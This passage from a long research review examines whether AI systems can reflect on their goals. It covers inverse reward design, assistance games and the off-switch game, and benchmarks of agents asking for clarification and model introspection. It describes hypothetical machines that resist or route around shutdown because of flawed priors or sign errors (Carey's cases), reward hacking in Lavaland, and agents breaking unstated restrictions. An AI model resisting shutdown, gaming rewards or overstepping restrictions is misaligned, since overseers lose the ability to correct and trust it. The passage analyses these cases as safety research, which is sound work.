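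This seems right, and it explains why the reason for wanting diamonds settled the question about carbon-14 when the definition could not. The diamond example also supports the critics better than CoinRun did, because reflecting on the training levels could not have helped in CoinRun. Here, a system that can relate its goal to the goal's purpose has an advantage over one that can only look for the nearest match. But Demski's proposal still depends on inferring what people would endorse, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this requires assumptions as well as evidence from behaviour. People may also disagree about the right revision, or have no view yet.

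### Constantin's argument and the replies

Sarah Constantin's *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer* (2023) gives ontological shifts as one reason to think dangerous AI is a long way off. She expected AI that is both general and an agent to take more than ten years. In her view, an agent needs an adequate model of the world, the ability to reason about the effects of its actions, and a goal that stays the same when its concepts change. She argues that machine learning provides no method for keeping a goal the same through such a change. For example, she writes that a chess engine trained on only one representation of the game would generally be unable to use what it knows in another.

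The chess example is more about lost competence than about goals. Suppose one format is a picture of the board and the other lists each piece's square. Every position in the first corresponds to exactly one position in the second, and checkmate is the same in both, so an engine that knew the correspondence would know what to aim for. The diamond machine, by contrast, could know both of its theories perfectly and still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

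In the discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that anybody can connect a chess network to a vision network and have it play from pictures. Another replied that this involves two networks and some connecting code, and that the chess network alone still couldn't read a picture. A third compared specialised networks to brain regions and argued that what matters is what the whole system can do. That standard is fair, and Freeborn's account of understanding uses a similar one. But it doesn't address where the connection between the networks comes from, which in the first commenter's example is code written by a programmer.

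Programmers can write such connections quite generally. In *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy Value Networks*, Soemers (2024) moved trained networks, which suggest moves and estimate who is winning, between variants of the same board game. The tests covered 150 pairs of variants from nine games, which differed in board size, board shape or what counted as a win. The transfer relied on rules for deciding which parts of two games were roughly equivalent. People wrote these rules once for a library of more than 1,000 games, rather than separately for each pair. The work shows that knowledge can move between formats when people supply the rules for translating it.

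Another commenter on Constantin's essay doubted that machines would lack data about causes, since a program that plays video games can easily collect data on the effects of its own actions. This commenter granted that machine learning might never find programs that detect when their own concepts are mistaken, but expected growing investment to bring leading researchers to the problem within 15 years. Someone else complained that the essay made the wrong concession, because if giving a machine the right goal is as hard as Constantin accepts, a later arrival date is no reason to stop worrying.

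In 2023, Constantin concluded that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals coherently and persistently. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games is strong evidence that this conclusion no longer holds. It also supports the commenter who expected machines to learn about causes from games, at least for small games with fixed rules.

Constantin's point about formats still holds for a narrow chess engine but not for general models. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour names for plain integers, and it probably learned that connection from its training data, without a programmer writing it. These results don't test whether a goal survives an ontological shift, though. Astra's theory of each game changed as it played, but the game kept track of whether Astra had won. Constantin's claim that machine learning has no method for keeping a goal through such a shift still stands, and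 her ten-year period has not ended.

### Whether capable systems converge on the same concepts

A method would be less urgent if capable systems tended to arrive at the same concepts, as they do in arithmetic. A machine could write "A" for the number two, but if it also held that A + 1 = 4, it would soon make mistakes. Some researchers suspect that many concepts of physical things are also hard to do without, and call them natural abstractions. If diamond is one of them, a machine that improves its understanding of physics will still have some way to identify diamonds, and a translation of its old goal will exist.

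In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this idea for neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared which items different networks represent as similar, and found that more capable language models matched networks trained on images more closely, although the overlap was still small. The following year Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate between the vectors that different models assign to passages of text. They didn't show it which vectors belonged to the same passage, yet its translations were close to the vectors the other model would have produced. Like de Blanc's procedure, their method learns maps in both directions, but it works on much larger models than the corridor model. The similar features that Yuan and Søgaard found across their Othello models also fit the hypothesis.

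Other results suggest that the convergence is partial. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours. A commenter on the online essay *varieties of doom* similarly argues that the results of a paper on resistance to adversarial images are more nuanced than a simple finding that representations converge.

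The orbit experiments by Liu and colleagues are a clearer counterexample. The length of the history a network was given determined whether it used mainly Kepler's concepts or Newton's, and either set was good enough to predict orbits. Translation between the two may still be possible, because a physicist can describe the same orbit either way. Similarly, anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

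Agreement between machines also differs from agreement with people. In 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with classic psychological data on how people sort things into categories. The models' broad categories resembled people's, but the models did worse at capturing how typical each member seems to people, for example that a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. This difference would matter little for diamonds, but it could matter a good deal for a word like "harm", where people often argue about the unusual cases.

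Two difficulties would remain even if machines and humans converged completely on the same concepts. First, a machine could share the human concept of diamond and still pursue something else. Second, if systems converge on whichever concepts predict the world best, they will drop those that refer to nothing real. They would all agree that there are no ghosts, and the woman who leaves food for her grandparents' ghosts would still need the kind of help Demski describes.

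## Systems designed to treat instructions as evidence of what people want

Demski's proposal requires a machine that treats its stated goal as open to correction, and engineers can design one. In several designs, the machine aims to do what people want and treats the reward function or order they give it as evidence of what that is. These designs are the clearest formal counterexample to the claim that a machine cannot question its instructions. Each is an ordinary program with fixed rules, but it can depart from the literal instruction when the wording may not express what its author wanted.

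### Working backwards from a written reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot called Rob to reach a target. She expects Rob to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and takes off points for grass. The function produces the behaviour she wants everywhere she has thought of. Then Rob comes to lava, which the function doesn't cover, and may drive into it if it maximises the function literally.

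Alice's reward function is a proxy for the true reward, which would score every outcome as she would. In inverse reward design, Rob works backwards from the proxy to infer the true reward.

1. Rob considers many candidates for the true reward.
2. For each candidate, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to write her proxy if that candidate were what she wanted. The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the training environment.
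3. It uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into a probability for each candidate.
4. It picks a route that does well even if the least favourable of the plausible candidates is the true one.

The formula for the third step is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

- w is a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares it crosses.
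- w̃ is the list of weights that Alice wrote, and M̃ is the training environment she had in mind.
- φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that Rob would meet in M̃ by following w̃. Multiplying each amount by its weight in w and adding up the results gives w·φ̃, the score of that behaviour if w is the true reward.
- β is how good a designer Rob takes Alice to be. If β is zero, her choice of proxy carries no information.
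- Z(w) is the total of the same exponential over all the proxies Alice could have written, which turns the scores into probabilities.
- P(w) is the probability of w before Rob takes the proxy into account, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose Alice could have written only two proxies, one that takes Rob round the grass and one that takes it across three squares of grass. Let β be 1, and ignore the length of the routes. If she loses a point for each square of grass Rob crosses, the proxies lead to scores of 0 and −3, so the probability that she writes the first is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻³), or 95 per cent. If she doesn't care about grass, the probability is 50 per cent. The first proxy is therefore evidence, by about 1.9 to 1, that she dislikes grass. But it is no evidence about lava, because there was none in the training environment. The amount of lava in φ̃ is therefore zero, and every possible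 weight on lava fits equally well, just as both goals fitted the levels with the coin on the right.

Uncertainty alone would not keep Rob out of the lava. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely. A straight route of five steps that crosses one square of lava would score −15, −5 or +5, while a detour of nine steps would always score −9. The straight route has the better average, −5, so a robot that maximised its average score would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have Rob compare the routes' worst scores, so Rob takes the detour, whose worst score is −9 rather than −15.

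They tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the test map was lava. When the robot could identify each type of terrain directly, inverse reward design avoided the lava reliably and did much better than following the proxy literally. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of which stood for lava. It still avoided the lava if Alice's proxy used those numbers directly. Both methods did worse if a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as the target, which misled the robot that followed the proxy literally. Inverse reward design did worse because what the proxy left uncertain was harder to infer from the labels than from the original numbers.

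Caution also helped against reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. The robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training. In the test, some lava squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot could not tell from the training map which sensor Alice's reward should have relied on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

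The method works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. In Lavaland the candidates were weighted sums of features. If the features had been the amounts of red, green and blue in each square, probably no weighted sum would have matched what Alice wanted. Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid good things that were missing from training, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be an important part of the solution.

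Rob has a limited form of all four parts of reflection. It represents both the behaviour its proxy produces and the proxy's purpose, compares the two, and changes its route as a result. But engineers supplied the features, the model of Alice and the rule of caution. They also gave Rob its objective and a description of its training environment as data, which an ordinary trained network doesn't have. The design refutes the critics' claim about machines in general, but it doesn't show what training alone can produce.

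### Assistance games

*Inverse Reward Design* treats the reward function a person writes as evidence of what they want, and an assistance game extends this to anything a person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the values that determine that reward. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible set of values, and updates it as the two interact. The computer scientist Stuart Russell states the principles behind the approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

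An assistance game differs from inferring values from behaviour alone because the human knows that the assistant is trying to learn and can teach it. Suppose a woman wants either tea or coffee. She needs the kettle to make tea, but she can make coffee equally well with the kettle or the coffee machine. An assistant that starts with even odds and sees her reach for the kettle can put the probability of tea at only two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such a limit exists whenever the best actions for one goal are a subset of the best actions for another. But if she knows that the assistant is watching, she can always use the coffee machine when she wants coffee. An assistant that expects this can then conclude that she wants tea when she uses the kettle.

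Most early experiments used small grids and about ten possible reward settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to a building game like Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This range is much closer to the variety of things people ask for, although the game's rules are still known and fixed.

### The value of a veto

The best-known result about assistance games concerns a robot that a human may want to switch off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and that she knows which.

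| Robot's choice | Action is good (70%) | Action is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and allow a veto | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Suppose a robot's only objective is to benefit a human, and it estimates a 70% chance that an action is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, she can stop the action whenever it is bad, and the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Leaving the switch alone is therefore better by 6, even though the robot already estimates that the action is probably good.

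Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If U is the value of the action and the human decides rationally, the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Here they are 7 and 6, so Δ is 6. Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot were certain, it would gain nothing by asking.

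The proof depends on the human's decision carrying information. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth 0.5, and the robot should act at once, which is worth 1. If she instead makes the wrong decision with probability ε, she approves a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring is worth 7(1 − ε) − 6ε, or 7 − 13ε. That is more than 1 as long as she is wrong less than 46 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the switch, such as a toddler whom a self-driving car is taking to preschool.

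A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes from its user. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely for the hotel's worth to its user. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the user's answer misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking. People misspeak and deceive themselves more often than that. The assistant might still listen to her answer, but it would book the hotel even if she said no.

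Neth also points out that the off-switch result assumes a robot that maximises expected value. Some decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes can make an agent avoid information, because new evidence might mislead it. The worst-case planning in Lavaland gives all the weight to the worst outcome, so engineers cannot assume that the off-switch guarantee holds for a robot that plans this way. Making the robot more uncertain is only a partial solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies defers more readily but is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

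### Errors in the machine's starting point

These calculations assume that the robot's uncertainty is reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives cases in which a programming error removes the reason to defer. In one, a machine can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have put a plus sign where there should be a minus, in which case the machine calculates the risky path as worth 2 or 54. Both numbers are more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky path whatever the human says, and ignores an instruction to shut down on the way.

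This causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since the machine gains at most 2 in any other case, the arrangement's overall expected value is negative. Carey notes that a mistaken prior can have the same effect.

In the off-switch example, suppose the robot's prior gives the −20 outcome a probability of zero, although it really happens 30 per cent of the time. By the robot's calculation, acting is worth 10, and asking is worth less than 10 if there is any chance that the human will wrongly say no. So it acts without asking. If she objects anyway, her objection changes nothing, because under the robot's prior it can only be a mistake. The robot actually gets an average of 1 from acting, when it could have had 7.

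Carey proposes instead that the machine obey a shutdown instruction without calculating whether it should. In the example with the two paths, the human can then tell the machine to take the safe path and shut it down if it does anything else. This is worth 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can shut it down, it will take that route. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, in a system with no incentive to remove or avoid it. He discusses several ways of adjusting the rewards to eliminate that incentive, and finds that they either make the machine shut down needlessly or fail if avoiding the shutdown switch brings even a slight benefit.

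### Russell's answer

The blog essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports Russell's reply to a closely related objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that a machine with a flawed way of learning human values could refuse to be switched off, extract all the information it needs from people, and then pursue whatever its method concludes. Russell answers that a machine should begin with a weak prior, spread over many possibilities, and converge gradually. It would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. While uncertain, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

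The off-switch example supports Russell's answer if the robot starts with a 1 per cent probability, rather than zero, that its action is bad. Suppose the human is wrong 5 per cent of the time and her mistakes are independent. Each objection is then 19 times as likely if the action is bad as if it is good, so two objections raise the probability that it is bad from 1 to 78 per cent, and the robot should stop. If the robot had started from zero, no number of objections would have changed that probability. But even starting from 1 per cent, the robot would not have asked the human before acting, because asking is then worthwhile only if she is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time.

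Russell adds that a small error need not be a disaster. If the error in a machine's final idea of what people want loses them only 0.1 per cent of the possible benefit, they will probably still be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops looking for evidence when it expects to learn nothing more that is worth the effort, and its best estimate may still be far from what people value at that point. The essay concludes that the disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

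Such a system could keep an error that evidence cannot correct, in at least two ways. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations fit any behaviour as well as the correct explanation does, so evidence from behaviour cannot rule them out if the prior favours them. Carey's machine had the correct prior over what the human valued, but the code that turned those values into rewards contained an error, which more evidence about her values would not have fixed. A broader prior could include the possibility of a sign error, but Carey points out that no one can compute with a prior over everything that might be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes one of the main results conditional on the "support and bias" of the prior, meaning which goals it allows and which it favours. Russell's answer is convincing for errors that evidence can correct, but Carey's simple shutdown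 module is still worth having for the others.

### Whether language models ask

Language models are not built as assistance games. As the essay on Russell and Yudkowsky points out, gradient descent offers no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human goals. Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning systems, but language models are among them. They might still have learned to treat a request as imperfect evidence of what a person wants, and researchers have tested whether they do.

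Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. Most of the models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous, but when simply asked the questions, the models almost always answered them. Even the models that most often asked for clarification did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and less often still when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

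The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success at detection came from overusing the label. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also well behind those of 2026. And a model that doesn't ask may still have detected the ambiguity, since guessing may take less effort. People often guess too: *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people following building instructions rarely asked about ambiguous wording directly. One builder, told to do "the same thing", just started building. In the off-switch game's terms, a clarifying question is worth asking only if its expected benefit outweighs the interruption, and when the original question is about a film, it often doesn't.

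The gain can be much larger when a model acts on someone's behalf. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a sales report. One version is complete, and in the other six the goal, the background information or the restrictions are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, three times on each version, for 20,160 runs in total. They scored whether the agent finished the intended task and, separately, whether it kept to the intended restrictions.

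When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. Part of that fall came from agents that reasonably stopped to ask questions, which the researchers never answered. When the restrictions were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the rate of compliance with them fell by 73.0 points. The agents remained competent but did things that the intended instructions ruled out, which is the same kind of failure as the second courier's.

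To estimate how much an answer would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. With this change, much of the unfinished work counted as done, but most of the violations remained. This suggests that agents tend to ask when they cannot tell what to produce, and seldom ask when they can finish the job by doing something the user would have forbidden. The test is harsh in that some versions left out a restriction entirely but still counted breaking it as a violation. Even without a stated rule, though, an assistant that finds someone's private credentials could reasonably ask before opening them. How often agents asked also depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself.

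An instruction can also be complete and wrong. People who report a software bug often include a guess about its cause, and *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that frequently followed such a guess when it was mistaken. In its tasks, the instruction contains a plausible but false diagnosis, and the agent can find the real cause only by giving more weight to what it observes than to the diagnosis. A robot using inverse reward design would treat the diagnosis as one more piece of evidence. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which tests ambiguous requests in conversations of several turns, most models handled more than 70 per cent of the requests correctly overall, but accuracy fell sharply by the second turn and further by the third, mainly because the models asked too few questions. Models that reason at length were not consistently better.

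Training can improve how models ask for clarification. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that they can discover only after starting work. Some agents never noticed the gap and were confident in a wrong belief, others noticed it but made the error anyway, and others asked broad questions that didn't identify the problem. The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on an F1 score. F1 generally combines precision, here the share of questions that were needed, with recall, the share of gaps that the model asked about. If a model asked ten questions and four of them covered four of the five gaps, its precision would be 0.4, its recall 0.8 and its F1 score 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.53. A model therefore scores poorly if it asks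 about everything or nothing.

After this training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in domains where it had not trained. This is evidence against the view that a fitted function can learn only a fixed list of situations in which to ask. But people had planted and checked every gap in these tasks, so the reward could be based partly on the gaps the model missed. This isn't possible for a restriction that neither the user nor the designer has thought of.

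## How well trained models know their own behaviour

If a model could tell what it was about to do and compare that with what people would want, it might avoid breaking even restrictions that nobody had thought of. That comparison depends on how accurately the model describes its own behaviour. Language models describe themselves fluently, but their descriptions may have little to do with how they actually behave.

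### Where a self-description comes from

Suppose a language model writes that it tends to give in when a user disputes a correct answer. It might be repeating its training data, since people have often written about chatbots that flatter their users. It might be inferring the tendency from its earlier replies in the conversation, as any reader could. Or the internal states that make it give in might also have produced the sentence. Most researchers would call the report introspection only in the last case.

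An accurate self-report does not show which of these happened. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its own structure. He therefore also requires that the report change if the internal state changes, and that this influence occur inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register the state as its own. This last condition rules out a case in which researchers push a network towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" simply because that word has become likely.

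Another test compares how well the model and an outsider with the same evidence can describe the model. If the outsider does equally well, there is no reason to suppose that the model used anything beyond that evidence. If the model does better, it may have what philosophers call privileged access.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind. They asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter of the word they would give if asked to continue a list of animals.

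1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict features of its own answers, such as a letter, whether a number was even, or whether a choice favoured wealth. It had to predict without writing out any reasoning.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a stronger model, to predict Llama's answers from the same number and mix of examples.
3. They tested both on sets of prompts that were not in this training.

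Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent, still below Llama's 48.5 per cent on itself.

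The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model. The fine-tuning included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. If it had been relying on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old answer more often than the new one.

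Binder and colleagues suggest that the network simulates itself, working out in a single pass the answer it would give and then the feature in question. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since one pass cannot produce a whole story. The advantage also disappeared for a more important behaviour, whether Llama would switch its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

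Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that two models with different training may predict each other poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection, so a fairer test would compare very similar models. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where the probabilities a model gives to strings of words reveal what it knows. A model that gives "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here" has in effect learned a rule of grammar. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better, and checked whether its answer matched its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model. They found no evidence that it did. However, their models had not been trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did this poorly before they were trained to.

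Later comparisons disagree on whether models have an advantage in explaining their own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports no consistent advantage over explaining another model's behaviour, and finds that general ability mattered at least as much. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer was a better guide to its behaviour than an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

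The disagreement may come partly from similarities between models. If all models fail the same hard questions, one model can predict another's failures from its own. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore looks separately at questions on which models disagree, and finds that models have an advantage of about 5 per cent over other models in predicting whether their own factual answers are correct. So models probably have some privileged access to their own behaviour, but it is small and depends heavily on the task.

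### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

Another possible control is to give a model a new tendency and check whether the model can report it. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples of risky choices. The examples never used a word such as "risk-seeking", so the models could not have copied such a word from them. Asked about themselves afterwards, the models described themselves as risk-seeking with significant accuracy.

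Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the tendencies numerical. They invented 100 preferences, each belonging to a character with one type of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each. The character picked the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

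where x is how much of an attribute the option has and w is its weight. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 60 and ceiling height a weight of −20, and two flats differ only in these. A flat with 0.5 for light and 1 for height scores 30 − 20 = 10. One with 0.3 for light and 0 for height scores 18, so he takes the darker flat with the low ceiling.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character but never showed the models the weights. They estimated the weights each model was using from its new choices, and in separate conversations asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The reports therefore accounted for 25 to 29 per cent of the variation in the weights (the square of each correlation).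 Without the fine-tuning, the same models gave reports with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result.

Training also made the models' self-reports more accurate. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlation also rose for preferences the researchers had never instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

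Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices might have produced two separate habits, choosing like him and describing him correctly. Two studies make it less likely that such habits are completely separate. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), accurate self-report appeared much later in training than the behaviour it described, although nobody trained the model to report on itself. The researchers also found signs that the report and the behaviour share a cause in one part of the network. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models' behaviour drifted while the explanations they were learning from stayed the same, and the models' own explanations changed with their behaviour.

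### How people compare

Critics who dismiss these models' reports about themselves as unreliable should apply the same standard to people. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what caused their behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases give a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, just as an onlooker would.

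People do better on some tasks. In the study that Plunkett and colleagues cite as the best human result, the weights people reported correlated with the weights they used at about 0.80, not far above the trained models' 0.75. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because they had just practised on correct answers. But people's self-knowledge is imperfect too, so imperfect self-knowledge alone does not show that a system is unable to reflect.

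### Adding a concept and asking about it

All these experiments infer what happens inside a model from its answers. Lindsey instead changed the inside and checked whether the answers followed, a method he calls concept injection. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations when it was about to respond to a request to tell him about bread, then subtracted the average for other words. If h is the network's activity at some layer while it handles a new question and v is this pattern, injection replaces h with

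h + αv

where α sets the strength. He told the model that he might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

When Lindsey injected a pattern representing a concept into Claude Opus 4.1 at the best layer and strength, the model noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best of the models tested. The model had to report noticing something before it wrote the concept's name, so it could not have got the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial models never claimed to notice one, though that result is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. To check whether injection simply makes models say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found that the models did not say yes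 more often than they did without an injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented a reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no similar effect, so the model was evidently using a trace of its earlier state to judge what it had intended.

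Open models show the effect too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues traced it to a two-stage circuit. Early features respond to a disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model deny detecting it. Models trained only to predict text lacked this circuit. Removing the internal patterns linked to refusing requests raised detection by 53 per cent with few extra false alarms, so ordinary tests may understate what models can detect.

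What the models detect is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), ran more than 87,000 injection trials with 821 concepts on two open models. The models often detected that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it, and defaulted to common words such as "apple". This failure may be partly due to the particular models tested, because *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters learned to name injected concepts that were not in its training.

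*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about Lindsey's design. The model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone altered its activations, so it could report these injections correctly just by noticing that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activations directly. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two cases apart, so they seem to detect unusual states in general.

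Singh and colleagues compare the missing ability to reflection in programming languages such as 3-Lisp, where a program can obtain a description of its own state and act on it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold would do well on the injection test without describing the system's state. Such an alarm could still be useful, since it might make a system stop and ask, but it could not identify what had gone wrong.

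### What a model can put into words

A model's reports might be accurate about some of its processing and blind to the rest. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, found a division of this kind, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token, they looked for the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They calculated

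J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

which measures how much a small change in the activity h at one layer shifts the activity in the final layer, where the network reads off its next token. E is an average over positions in a thousand texts, so that the patterns reflect what the model is generally ready to say. The researchers call the space of combinations of a few such patterns the J-space.

When researchers asked a model to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". Replacing that pattern with the one for "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". The researchers then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent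 when they swapped the rest.

The model also reasons with these patterns. It answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but 6 when the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the network. In the terms Brian Cantwell Smith used for 3-Lisp, the states the model can describe are connected to the computation rather than just a commentary on it.

Much of what the model does bypasses the reportable states in its J-space, however. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no number was active in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there, and swapping them changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines. So the model already had the information, but could report it only once a question had brought it into the J-space. A person who asks a model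 why it acted may therefore get an accurate account of its reportable states that leaves out the process that produced the action. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

### Self-prediction in unfamiliar situations

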